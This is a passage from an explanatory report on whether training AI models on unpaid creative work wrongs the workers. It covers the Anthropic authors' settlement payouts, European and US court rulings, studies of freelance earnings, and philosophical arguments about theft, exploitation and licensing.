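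The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Stein's decision will not end the litigation. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright suits in that month.

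### German and British rulings and new statutes

In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in reply to simple prompts. The court concluded that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics and that Germany's copyright exception for text and data mining did not cover them.

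A week earlier the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about an image model. Getty Images, a photograph agency, had sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that any of it took place in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an infringing copy. The judge rejected this argument because the model did not store the photographs. She found only limited trade mark infringement, where generated pictures carried Getty's watermark.

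The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because models memorise some works far more than others. The Munich case concerned famous lyrics that the model could reproduce, while in the London case Getty did not show that the model contained its pictures. Both were first-instance decisions, and the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal.

The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiled a huge public index of captioned images from the web, for copying one of his photographs while checking it. A Hamburg court dismissed his claim in 2024, and the appeal court upheld the dismissal in December 2025. European law lets even companies copy works for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form, so an artist who never heard of the opt-out may have no claim.

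New laws mostly require disclosure and do not address payment. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and adopt a policy for respecting opt-outs. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and older ones have until August 2027. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a description of their training data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to report on copyright and AI but did not change the rules on training. Australia's government ruled out a training exception in 2025. Harfield reports growing opposition there to an AI copyright proposal in November 2026.

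### What the Anthropic settlement pays

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over its pirated library. The company settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, and another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the deal on 20 July 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) covers 482,460 works, which comes to $3,109 each before fees. The court noted that $3,000 per work was four times the usual legal minimum of $750 for infringement. It was far below the maximum of $150,000, but the authors might have lost at trial and received nothing.

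The settlement pays only for works that somebody claimed. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) points out that a low response would therefore have raised the payment for each claimed work, as some authors had hoped. But rights holders claimed more than nine works in ten. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Status Report* (2026), which the authors' lawyers filed in September, puts the final number of claimed works at 449,731. The court awarded the lawyers $101.6 million, just under 7 per cent of the settlement, although the agreement let them request up to 25 per cent.

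By then Anthropic had paid in $1.05 billion plus interest. The lawyers expected fees, expenses and a reserve to leave about $991 million for the first distribution, or $2,203.56 a work. The last $450 million, less about $30 million in remaining fees, should add about $930 a work, bringing the total for each claimed work to roughly $3,140. That is slightly more than the original division suggests, because interest and the money from unclaimed works together exceed the fees.

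Payments began reaching writers in the week of 23 November, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*. The official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, gave the same week and warned that works whose owners disagreed about the split would have to wait. Anthropic must pay the last $450 million by September 2027, or within 30 days of what the agreement calls a qualifying funding event. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) treats the company's November flotation as such an event, which would make the money due in December.

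A writer's share depends on the contract with the publisher. For trade and academic books, the default is an even split between writer and publisher. Textbooks have no default, and *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the Textbook and Academic Authors Association told the court many publishers were claiming 85 to 95 per cent. The association added that some authors had no copy of their contract and that a lawyer would cost more than they could win. A court-appointed official decides disputes that the two sides can't settle, so the lowest shares below are based on what publishers have asked for and may not be what authors get.

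| Author's position | Author's share | First payment | Likely total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published, owns all rights | 100% | $2,204 | $3,140 |
| Trade or academic author on the default split | 50% | $1,102 | $1,570 |
| Textbook author whose publisher gets 85% | 15% | $331 | $470 |
| Textbook author whose publisher gets 95% | 5% | $110 | $157 |
| Author of a book outside the settlement | None | $0 | $0 |

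Many books fall in the last row. To qualify, a book needed a standard identifying number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office, which many foreign and self-published authors never obtain. The listed works are about 7 per cent of the seven million copies that Anthropic downloaded. Some of the other copies were duplicates, but the court also rejected requests to widen the list, including some from Italian publishers. Albanese reports that writers' organisations have asked publishers to use part of their share to pay authors who were excluded because nobody had registered their books.

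The settlement compensates authors for piracy and is not a licence for training. Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful. The authors gave up their claims over past copying but kept any claims over what Claude produces and over anything Anthropic has done since 25 August 2025. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, according to the Authors Guild, but this does not affect models that already exist.

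### Who receives licence money

Licensing, often proposed as the answer to unpaid training, can work for self-employed authors. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some non-fiction authors $2,500 per book for a three-year training licence, which they could refuse, and would keep another $2,500 itself. The Authors Guild approved of asking authors for permission but thought half was too much for the publisher.

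Employees are in a weaker position, since their employer usually owns the work and can keep the fee. The editors who wrote Westlaw's headnotes don't own them, and Thomson Reuters' victory over ROSS gives them no right to a payment. In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let its video generator use Disney characters, according to The Law Reporters. An animator who drew one of those characters on salary has no copyright in it, so any share of the income would have to come from a union contract or the company's goodwill. The French newspaper Le Monde has agreed to pass a quarter of its AI licensing income to its journalists.

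People who write online without pay have even less claim to licensing income. When Reddit prepared to go public in early 2024, it disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. Reddit did not share this income with the users who wrote the posts.

One disputed point in the OpenAI case is whether developers could license everything they use. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in its brief that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. Sag answers that developers sign some of these licences to get access to material or avoid a lawsuit, that such deals don't establish a wider market, and that licensing at internet scale is impossible. Traverse Legal's *AI Copyright Litigation* lists this among three questions American courts have yet to settle, along with how to treat pirated copies and competition from AI output.

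Sag has a good point about forum posts and personal web pages, whose authors nobody could trace and pay at a reasonable cost. The argument is much weaker for books, because HarperCollins contacted its authors, and those running the Anthropic settlement found the owners of nearly half a million works within months.

### What it would cost to pay for training data

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025), Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text from scratch for each of 64 LLMs released between 2016 and 2024. Even assuming deliberately low wages, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the computing needed to train the model.

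A rough calculation for one model, using illustrative round numbers, gives a similar answer. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or some 11.7 trillion words. People typing 30 words a minute nonstop would need 6.5 billion hours to produce them. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, they would earn $47 billion. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of processor time, which would cost some $62 million at $2 an hour. The writing would cost about 760 times as much as the computing.

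The result depends heavily on the wage and typing speed. On these assumptions, a 100,000-word book is worth $400, far less than the $3,000 in the Anthropic settlement. Applying the settlement's price of three cents a word to all the text would raise the total to about $350 billion, but nobody would pay that rate for the spam, duplicates and old forum arguments it includes.

The cost of rewriting a text may differ from what anyone owes for using it. A newspaper reporter already received a salary for writing an article, and most people who post online never expected to be paid. A developer facing a bill of $47 billion would also have used less text, as the CommonCanvas team did with pictures. Kandpal and Raffel's estimate still shows how much human work the models depend on, and it rules out the idea that developers left people unpaid because the sums were too small to matter.

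Rijo reports that the publishers suing OpenAI claim rights in 10.8 million works. If OpenAI infringed all of them, statutory damages under copyright law would total $8.1 billion at the usual minimum of $750 per work. OpenAI owes none of this if its training was fair use, and some of the works may not qualify for statutory damages, but the possibility of such a large award gives the company a strong reason to settle or license.

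### What has happened to earnings

The best evidence comes from websites where clients hire freelancers, because these keep records of jobs and payments. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou used records from one such site, Upwork, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024). They compared freelancers in writing-related work, which ChatGPT can do, with freelancers in less exposed occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The exposed freelancers won about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. Design freelancers also lost work after image generators appeared. Past success didn't protect freelancers, and the most successful may have lost more.

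In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied nearly 1.4 million job advertisements on another large platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for work that it could automate, such as writing and coding, had fallen by 21 per cent compared with jobs that need manual skills. Advertisements for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 per cent after image generators became popular. These figures measure demand on one platform and don't measure what individual illustrators earned. Some clients may also have kept hiring people they already knew without advertising.

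It is reasonable to attribute much of the change in both studies to AI, because exposed and unexposed work diverged just after the new tools came out. But the studies cover the first months of tools much weaker than those on sale now. Losses today could be larger, although freelancers may also have moved into other work.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no such loss among employees. It linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including journalism, marketing and software development, to official records of their pay. Those who used chatbots, or whose employers encouraged them to, earned and worked about as much as the rest, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent up to 2024. This is strong evidence against a general collapse in pay during that period. The study provides little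 evidence about illustrators or novelists, who were not in the sample, or about freelancers who lost clients.

Translators have faced automation for longer. *Lost in Translation* (2025), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, compares American regions where people took up Google Translate at different rates. Translator employment grew more slowly where use was higher, and the paper estimates that by 2023 the United States had about 28,000 fewer translator jobs than it would have had otherwise. Most of this happened before ChatGPT, so it is evidence about machine translation and should not count against today's chatbot companies.

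Much of the evidence on illustrators and authors comes from surveys. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British union, surveyed about 800 members. Among illustrators, 26 per cent said they had lost work to generative AI and 37 per cent said it had reduced the value of their income. Among translators, the figures were 36 and 43 per cent. Members who had lost work had more reason to reply, and an illustrator can't always know why a client stopped offering work. But the answers point in the same direction as the records from the freelance platforms, which makes them harder to dismiss.

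Evidence for musicians is the weakest. A much-cited 2024 study for CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, predicted that AI would put 24 per cent of music creators' income at risk by 2028. This is a forecast rather than a recorded loss, and the organisation that commissioned it collects royalties.

None of these studies separates the effect of training on unpaid work from the effect of AI in general. A client who replaces a copywriter with a chatbot would probably do the same if the chatbot's developer had paid for every book. So the studies support the complaint about displacement, at least for freelance writers and designers, but they can't show that a particular author lost money because a developer used their work.

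### How to check the charge against a particular developer

A customer can test the charge against one company by working through these questions:

1. What work did the company use? A judge's finding or the company's own admission is good evidence. A lawsuit only shows what someone alleges, and the lack of a lawsuit doesn't show that a company licensed its data.
2. How did the company get it? Downloading from a pirate site, copying public web pages, scanning purchased books and using customers' posts are different acts, and American judges have already treated some of them differently.
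3. Does the evidence concern the model in the product? An AI-using firm may have bought its model from someone else, and the developer may have changed its data since the events in court.
4. Who gave permission? If the company points to its licences, find out whether the makers could refuse or only their employers and publishers could.
5. Who received the money? A total such as $1.5 billion means little until someone works out the payment for each work and the maker's share of it.
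6. What has a court decided, and where? Check whether the ruling covers training, pirated copies or the model's output, and whether an appeal is pending.
7. Whose earnings fell? Look for records of jobs or pay from before and after the tool appeared, with a comparison group, and check that the workers in the study do the same kind of work as those the charge is about.

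## Whether training on unpaid work wrongs the workers

Artists who call generative AI theft are usually making a moral claim. A judge who rules that a developer's copying was fair use decides only that American law allows it, which leaves open whether the developer treated people badly. The philosophers who write about this mostly discuss pictures, and they disagree more about what the artists' grievance is than about whether they have one. Developers should ask permission if the wrong lies in not asking, and pay if it lies in not paying, but neither would do much for an illustrator whose main complaint is that she has lost her clients.

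### What "theft" could mean

Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, defends the charge of theft at length but first discards several versions of it. An open letter from artists, journalists and academics had called the scraping of images the "greatest art heist in history", a phrase Goetze treats as emphasis. In a heist the owner loses the work, whereas an illustrator whose pictures a developer has downloaded still has them all.

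Plagiarism, in the sense of taking credit for someone else's work, looks more promising. Image generators sometimes reproduce a picture from their training data, but not often enough for this to be the main objection. A student who submits a generated picture as their own is also plagiarising, but the wrong is in deceiving the teacher, and there is no wrong if the student is open about it. The remaining complaint is that image generators imitate artists' styles. Users of Stable Diffusion got better fantasy scenes by adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist, to their prompts, and the developer disabled this only after he objected. Rutkowski and others say interest in their work has fallen since. But artists have always learned by imitating people they admire, and many users of image generators imitate nobody in particular, so this objection applies to some uses of the software and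 not to the training itself.

### The argument from Locke

The version that Goetze accepts is theft of labour. One protester compared developers to people who send robots into a farmer's field to harvest the wheat and deliver it to bakers. The bread may be excellent, but the farmer gets nothing for the wheat. The comparison fits the theory of property that John Locke put forward in the seventeenth century, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

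1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials that anyone may use mixes their labour with the result, and so owns it.
3. Artists make pictures by working on such materials, including ideas, stories and techniques.
4. So artists own their pictures.
5. Using what someone else owns without their permission is theft.
6. Developers used artists' pictures to build models without permission.
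7. So developers committed theft.

Locke's theory that people own whatever they mix their labour with faces a well-known objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or merely wastes the juice. Goetze sets this kind of difficulty aside, and this is reasonable because most people who reject Locke's theory still think that artists own their pictures in some sense.

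The step from ownership to theft is more doubtful, because owners seldom control every use of what they own. A homeowner can keep strangers out of the garden but can't stop a painter on the pavement from painting it and selling the picture. Anyone who calls training theft has to show that it is more like entering the garden without permission than like painting it from the pavement.

### Whether all art would then be theft

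Illustrators study other illustrators' pictures, usually without asking. If that isn't theft, training a model on pictures without permission doesn't seem to be theft either. Goetze replies that developers differ from art students in whether they had consent, how they affect who gets income and opportunities, and how closely they follow an old pattern of extraction.

The argument about consent starts from what people expect when they share something. A student who secretly copies a classmate's notes does wrong even if the notes are put to good use and the classmate still has them. People who tell their friends about their lives on Facebook have not thereby agreed to let advertisers use the information. Similarly, artists who posted pictures online knew that other artists would learn from them, but until recently few knew that anyone was collecting the pictures to train models. Goetze concludes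 that developers had to ask, since no accepted practice covered this new use, and that by not asking they treated artists merely as a means, on a scale that damages artists' self-respect. Karla Ortiz, an artist who has protested against AI image generators, said of her work in their data, "It feels like my identity."

This is the most persuasive part of the reply, although it may show a breach of trust rather than a theft. It needs limits, because new uses often arrive before anyone has agreed on rules for them, and not all of them are wrong. *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* (Perault, 2026) points out that search engines copied web pages without negotiating with each publisher, and that publishers and developers later worked out a voluntary standard, robots.txt, for telling crawlers to keep out. Most publishers were glad to be found. But a search engine sends readers to the page it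 copied, while an image generator does not send clients to the illustrator, so illustrators would have been less likely to agree if asked.

Developers sometimes reply that anyone who puts work online has tacitly consented to its use. Prindle Institute's *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?* calls this short-sighted, because the technology is so new. That answer works better for a picture posted in 2015 than for one posted in 2026, when most artists know what may happen to their work. But knowing about a practice is not the same as agreeing to it, especially for someone who can't find clients without a website. A sizeable minority of recent novels also carry a copyright-page statement forbidding AI training, according to *Don't train your model on my novel*. These statements probably have no legal force, but a developer who trains on such a book can't claim to have misunderstood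 the author's wishes.

Researchers who publish under open-access licences are at the other extreme. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Open Access AI Conundrum* (2025) acknowledges that these licences clearly allow machine learning, but argues that researchers chose them to reach more human readers, not to supply commercial AI companies with free data. They may well be disappointed, but they agreed to terms that permitted this use.

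The argument about distribution borrows again from Locke, who thought that people could take things from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Learning from a picture doesn't use it up, but a generator trained on billions of pictures produces new ones so quickly that it may leave human illustrators with little work. Goetze adds a principle from the American philosopher John Rawls, that inequalities are unjust unless they benefit the worst off. On this view, generative AI takes opportunities from struggling artists and enriches companies such as Google and Microsoft.

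Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a whole society, though, and it is hard to apply to a single trade. The poorest people in a country are mostly not illustrators, and some of them may gain from free pictures or free advice. The principle is also hard to use in support of a charge of theft. If a developer had trained an equally good generator only on pictures whose makers had consented, other illustrators would lose the same commissions. Their loss might be unjust, but the developer would not have stolen anything.

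Finally, Goetze compares developers to colonial powers that declared a right to someone else's land, extracted its value and left the inhabitants worse off. The comparison explains some of the anger, but it can't settle the argument. Colonists were robbers because the land belonged to other people, who lost it, whereas people still disagree about whether developers took something they had no right to use.

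### Shoemaker's case against calling it theft

Shoemaker (2024), in *Is AI art theft?*, concludes that copyright law ought not to forbid training on artists' work. Shoemaker imagines David Davidson, a digital artist who lives on commissions. He discovers that Midjourney, an image generator trained partly on his pictures, can imitate his style in seconds. Davidson might complain that he is losing business, that Midjourney is free-riding on his work, and that he no longer controls what appears in his style.

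Shoemaker takes the loss of business seriously but denies that it has anything to do with theft. Power looms ruined many weavers without taking any property from them. An illustrator put out of work by software is in much the same position, and doesn't deserve more protection than a weaver merely because copyright covers pictures and not weaving skills.

One answer is that art is different from dull or dangerous work, which people may be glad to hand over to a machine. Goetze cites the philosopher John Danaher, who worries that automation is reaching the activities that make life worth living. But people can still draw even if image generators can produce drawings. They may lose the chance to earn a living by it, and so to do it all day, but many weavers lost something similar. The argument from displacement therefore covers far more people than artists, and anyone who accepts it should be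 about as troubled by the loss of call-centre jobs.

The free-riding complaint comes closer to theft:

1. Developers profit from artists' work without sharing its cost.
2. It is wrong to profit from someone's work in this way.
3. So developers wrong artists.

Shoemaker objects that human artists do the same thing. An illustrator who grew up on comics profits from them all her life, and she owes their artists nothing beyond the price of the comics. To stop every profitable use of a picture, artists would need a right more like a patent, which lets an inventor forbid others to use an invention. Patents are hard to get for good reason. In the United States only 55.8 per cent of the applications filed between 1996 and 2005 succeeded, while anyone who makes an original drawing gets copyright automatically. If every drawing came with patent-like protection, artists would need licences for everything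 that had influenced them, and they would probably pay more to large media companies than they received. The underlying mistake is to assume that because something is valuable to other people, its maker has a right to control it. *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) calls this the "if value, then (property) right" fallacy.

A narrower right, against AI training alone, would not restrict human artists. Shoemaker calls this right ad hoc because its only purpose would be to protect artists from competition. If people really do find generated pictures a cheap and adequate substitute, customers stand to gain more than artists lose.

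The strongest support for the complaint about style comes from Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1785 that someone who publishes a book without permission makes the author speak against their will. But a developer who trains on Davidson's pictures doesn't show them to anybody, and a new picture in his style is not his picture. A user who passes it off as his is impersonating him, which is wrong whatever tool they use. Inference Magazine's *Bohemians at the Gate* illustrates the danger of letting artists own a style with the example of Hiroshi Kawano, a computer artist who made pictures based on Piet Mondrian's. If Mondrian had owned his style, he could have stopped Kawano and many later painters.

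One weak point in Shoemaker's case is that it depends partly on the claim that a finished generator contains no copies. Shoemaker compares the software to a notebook in which a visitor to the Louvre has written detailed general descriptions of the sculptures. The comparison reasonably describes what a model keeps from most works, but it doesn't fit works that a model has memorised, such as the Harry Potter novel that Cooper and colleagues extracted.

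The charge that a narrower right would be ad hoc is also hasty, because scale can turn a harmless act into a wrong. A neighbour can notice when someone leaves for work without wronging them, but a company would wrong residents if it filmed every front door in the city and sold the records, even though each observation would be no different from the neighbour's. Shoemaker accepts something similar at the end of the paper, comparing human artists to native plants, which compete but also enrich the soil, and AI pictures to an invasive species that could crowd them out. But he treats this as a reason for much more public funding of the arts, not for a new property right.

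Shoemaker and Goetze agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both think that distributive justice gives artists a serious complaint. They disagree about whether developers also wronged artists by not asking permission, which is the main issue in the argument over theft.

### McIntyre's two rights and Bozenhard's objection

James McIntyre (2026), in *The Right to Restrict AI Training*, looks for a right that would let creators keep machines away from their work without stopping people from learning from it. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, sets out McIntyre's two arguments and replies to them. One begins with the broad rights that Shoemaker rejects:

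1. Creators have patent-like rights to stop others from using their work, even without copying it.
2. When a human being learns from the work, that person's freedom of thought normally outweighs the creator's rights.
3. An AI model has no moral status, so it has no freedom of thought.
4. So creators may forbid AI training while people go on learning freely.

McIntyre ultimately doubts that creators have such extensive rights. Even if they did, the model's lack of freedom of thought would not be enough to justify a ban, because a ban would restrict the people who train the model. A linguist who uses software to study 10,000 novels is surely exercising freedom of thought. A company that uses software to turn the same novels into a product may not be, but a supporter of the ban would have to explain how to distinguish the two cases.

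McIntyre prefers an argument based on the rights of whoever owns the place where the work appears:

1. A gallery may ban photography while letting visitors look at the pictures.
2. A website's owner may likewise admit human readers and ban the crawlers that collect training data.
3. Creators can negotiate with galleries and websites for this protection.
4. So creators can restrict AI training without restricting human learning.

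This explains how someone can be allowed to look at a work but not to copy it, but Bozenhard objects that it gives the right to the wrong people. A few famous artists can bargain with a gallery or a large website. Most can't, and they depend on the site to find an audience. Meta has trained on its users' public posts dating back to 2007, and users in many countries had no practical way to opt out. An illustrator can leave Instagram, but that may be where her clients find her. In McIntyre's comparison, Meta is like a gallery that bans visitors' cameras and then photographs everything itself.

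Creators with their own websites are somewhat better placed. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) reports that they increasingly block crawlers, put up paywalls, remove their work, or use tools that corrupt it as training data, but that many don't trust anyone to respect their preferences. A right to keep crawlers out is of little use to artists who can't tell whether one has visited their site.

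Bozenhard proposes inspirational responsibility as a different basis for restricting AI training. People are answerable for how they use other people's work. Readers can blame a plagiarist, praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, and ask any writer to explain a borrowing. Holding people responsible in this way sustains attribution, originality and trust among creators. An AI system is not a person, so nobody can sensibly blame it or ask for its reasons. Society could therefore restrict AI training to protect the practice, without restricting human learning.

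But cameras and photocopiers can't answer for anything either, and people hold their users responsible. Bozenhard expects this reply and suggests that so many people share responsibility for an AI system that it is hard to hold any of them to account. That may be true of one odd sentence in a chatbot's answer, but it is less true of a decision to download millions of pirated books, which particular people at Anthropic made and a court has examined. The proposal is more convincing when applied to users. Someone who publishes a generated picture usually has no idea which artists it draws on, and so can't credit them or defend the borrowing. Bozenhard admits that the property right that would follow from the proposal still needs working out.

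### Exploitation without theft

Developers may have exploited people even if they stole nothing from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and allows that the victim may gain from the deal. In Locke's example, a merchant who sells anchors for £100 demands £5,000 from the captain of a ship in distress. The captain is better off paying than losing the ship, but the merchant has still treated him unfairly. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book *Exploitation* shaped the modern debate, argued that a deal can be unfair even when both sides consent to it and benefit from it. His test is roughly whether the price differs from the one that a competitive market would produce.

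Suppose that a developer offers a struggling illustrator $50 for the right to train on everything she has drawn, and she accepts because the rent is due. If other developers would have paid $2,000 had they known about her, Wertheimer could call this exploitation. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has pressed a challenge to such verdicts, known as the nonworseness problem:

1. The developer could permissibly have left the illustrator alone and paid her nothing.
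2. The $50 deal is better for her than that, and she agreed to it.
3. A deal that benefits someone, and that they agree to, can't be morally worse than leaving them alone.
4. So the deal isn't wrong.

*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* sets out the puzzle and goes further, arguing that many textbook cases of exploitation are not wrong, because the consent is valid. The usual reply is that an act can leave someone better off and still be worse than leaving them alone. A landlord has no duty to let a spare room, but one who lets it at double the rent because the applicant is a refugee with nowhere else to go has wronged someone they could have turned away. Another reply, specific to AI, is that each cheap licence helps a developer build something that may take work from other illustrators, who never agreed to the deal.

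Even if a deal is wrong, it may be better not to stop it. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, a paper about sweatshops, argues that people should sometimes allow wrongdoing in order to do more good. A campaign that ended $50 licences without securing better ones might leave the illustrator without the $50 and still behind on rent.

Most of the people whose work trained the best-known models never received an offer, however. Developers can't use Zwolinski's argument here, because there was no agreement and no payment to compare with being left alone. But Wertheimer's test doesn't fit these cases well either, since there was no price to call unfair. Karl Marx's account of exploitation, in which capitalists pay workers less than the value of what they produce, has the same problem because, as Goetze notes, the artists weren't selling their labour to AI developers.

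The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two forms of exploitation that might still apply. Structural exploitation occurs when the rules of a system unfairly benefit one group at another's expense. The rules on AI training arguably do this, because a large company can copy most of the web and defend itself in court for years, while an illustrator may never learn that a developer used her pictures. Harmful exploitation leaves the victim worse off and gives her less than she had a right to.

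Whether training on unpaid work harms a worker depends on what it is compared with. LAION-5B, a collection that developers have used to train image generators, lists nearly 5 billion captioned images. An illustrator with 500 pictures in it supplied about one ten-millionth of the total. If a developer had left hers out, the generator would have been just as good and she would have lost the same clients. The use of her pictures therefore did her almost no harm, although the use of everyone's pictures may have ended her career. If this is a wrong, it is a wrong against illustrators as a group, which supports a union's claim better than an individual's accusation of theft.

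Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025) argue in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* that developers owe creators roughly what the creators' work would have cost on the market, because developers benefited from labour that was not intended as a gift. The law of unjust enrichment can make people pay for a benefit they had no right to keep for free. The argument does not require showing that developers stole the work or agreed to pay for it. Under this argument, creators could claim payment for the training but could not stop it.

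People often benefit from one another's work without owing anything. A café that fills up because a theatre has opened next door doesn't have to share its takings. But the café's owner only happened to be nearby, while AI developers deliberately collected people's work as a raw material. Copyhype, a blog that defends copyright, notes that AI companies pay their engineers, chip makers and power suppliers, and asks why authors should be the exception.

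Shoemaker's point about human artists also applies here, since they too seek out other people's work to use. One reply is that artists give something back. An illustrator who borrows from others also makes pictures for others to borrow from, and she can take only a few commissions away from anyone, whereas a developer borrows from everybody and its product can compete with all of them at once. This difference is a reasonable ground for saying that the developer owes creators something, but a weaker ground for letting any one of them forbid the training, as the accusation of theft seems to imply.

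### The freedom to learn

The main defence of training without permission is that people are free to learn from anything they can lawfully read. Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, Perault argues that people may analyse and build on any information they can lawfully access, and that they don't lose this freedom by using a machine. Training a model is a way of analysing information with a machine, so on this view developers may train, without asking or paying, on anything they can lawfully access.

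The blogger giovanh (2025), in *Why training AI can't be IP theft*, reaches a similar conclusion from how copyright works. Copyright reserves a few acts for the creator, such as making copies, and leaves everyone free to do the rest. Learning is not one of the reserved acts, and nobody can separate it from looking at a work. giovanh thinks artists are right to complain about companies that use their work to compete with them, but expects that a legal right to control learning would hurt human artists.

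Neither defence covers piracy. Perault accepts that developers may not get round a paywall, and giovanh calls Meta's use of pirated books crime for profit. So the freedom to learn may excuse a developer that trained on the open web or on books it bought, but it does not excuse Anthropic's and Meta's downloads from shadow libraries.

A more popular version of the defence has the model itself doing the learning. Boyd (2024), in *When Is Fair Use "Fair" for AI (and When Is It "Use")?*, sets it out like this:

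1. People may take in large amounts of other people's work, learn from it and profit from what they then create.
2. An AI system can do the same things.
3. The only relevant differences are how much the system takes in and how fast.
4. Quantity and speed make no moral difference.
5. So companies may build systems that do this.

Boyd objects that the argument relies on personification. Udio, which makes an AI music generator, wrote that its model had "listened" to recordings as students do. Listening and studying are things that people do, and applying the words to software skips over what has to be proved. The claim about quantity and speed is also doubtful, because doing something on a larger scale can make it worse, as a city full of cameras is worse than one observant neighbour.

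Perault avoids the first of these problems, because on his account the learners are people. But unlike a student reading novels, engineers can train a model on a million of them without coming to know any. The engineers gain a product, and their customers may benefit by learning a great deal from it. Still, a customer's freedom to learn doesn't obviously entitle the company to free materials, any more than the freedom to read entitles publishers to free paper.

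Perault also argues that compulsory licences would hurt start-ups most, because large companies can better afford the fees and the lawyers. That is a good practical reason to design any payment scheme carefully, but it doesn't show that illustrators should bear the cost of keeping the AI market competitive.

### The learnright and other ways of paying

Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, propose a compromise in which copyright holders would gain a new exclusive right, the "learnright", to license their work for AI training, while people would remain free to learn as before. The justification is that AI systems process information far faster and more cheaply than people can. The proposal therefore depends on the claim that scale matters morally, which defenders of the freedom to learn deny.

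The learnright wouldn't apply to human artists, so it would meet Shoemaker's worry about them. Pasquale and colleagues also expect market competition to keep licence prices reasonable, because AI can learn from so many sources. That may reassure developers more than authors, because if a developer can easily replace one illustrator's pictures with another's, neither illustrator can charge much for a licence.

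The money might also go to someone other than the workers. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) notes that many working authors have transferred their copyright to publishers, labels or studios. It also cites a British government assessment that most reported licensing deals are between large rights holders and large developers. For this reason, EFF, an American digital-rights group, doubts that a licensing requirement would protect artists' incomes. It repeats the writer Cory Doctorow's comparison of artists to a bullied child, who gains nothing from extra lunch money if the bully takes it.

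| Proposal | Can the maker refuse? | Who receives the money? | What it does about lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnright | Only if they own the copyright | The copyright holder | A little, by making AI more expensive |
| Unjust-enrichment claim | No | Creators whose claims succeed | A little, for the same reason |
| Levy on AI companies | No | Whoever the law names | Depends on how the government spends it |
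| Public funding for the arts | No | Artists who receive grants | Supports some artists directly |

### An illustrator, a programmer and a forum writer

The first case is a freelance illustrator who owns her copyrights, posted her pictures before 2022 to attract clients, and has since lost half of those clients. Almost every argument above applies to her. Nobody asked her permission to train on the pictures, she could not have foreseen that use, and she received nothing for helping to build a competitor.

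Payment alone would probably not satisfy her, partly because she would receive so little. If developers paid $1 billion a year for the images in LAION-5B and divided it equally, each image would earn 20 cents, and her 500 pictures would bring in $100 a year. A scheme that measured influence might pay her more if users often asked for her style. *Dream machine* (2026) describes one start-up, Musical AI, that proposes to calculate how much each recording contributes to a model's output and to license it accordingly. But Goetze argues that royalties would leave the unfair distribution of opportunities in place, and that seems right. A right to refuse would not bring her clients back either, if a developer could train a good enough generator on the work of artists who agreed. Asking her permission would show her more respect, which matters to many artists, but she would still need other work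 or public support.

A salaried programmer has a weaker claim of theft. His employer owns the code he writes at work, and on Locke's theory people may sell what they make. If the employer licenses the code to an AI developer, the owner has consented and the programmer has been paid. Many creative workers seem to think of pay this way. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), every participant wanted compensation for work used in training, but they counted a job with the company as one form of it. They wanted additional money for freelancers and for people who had left.

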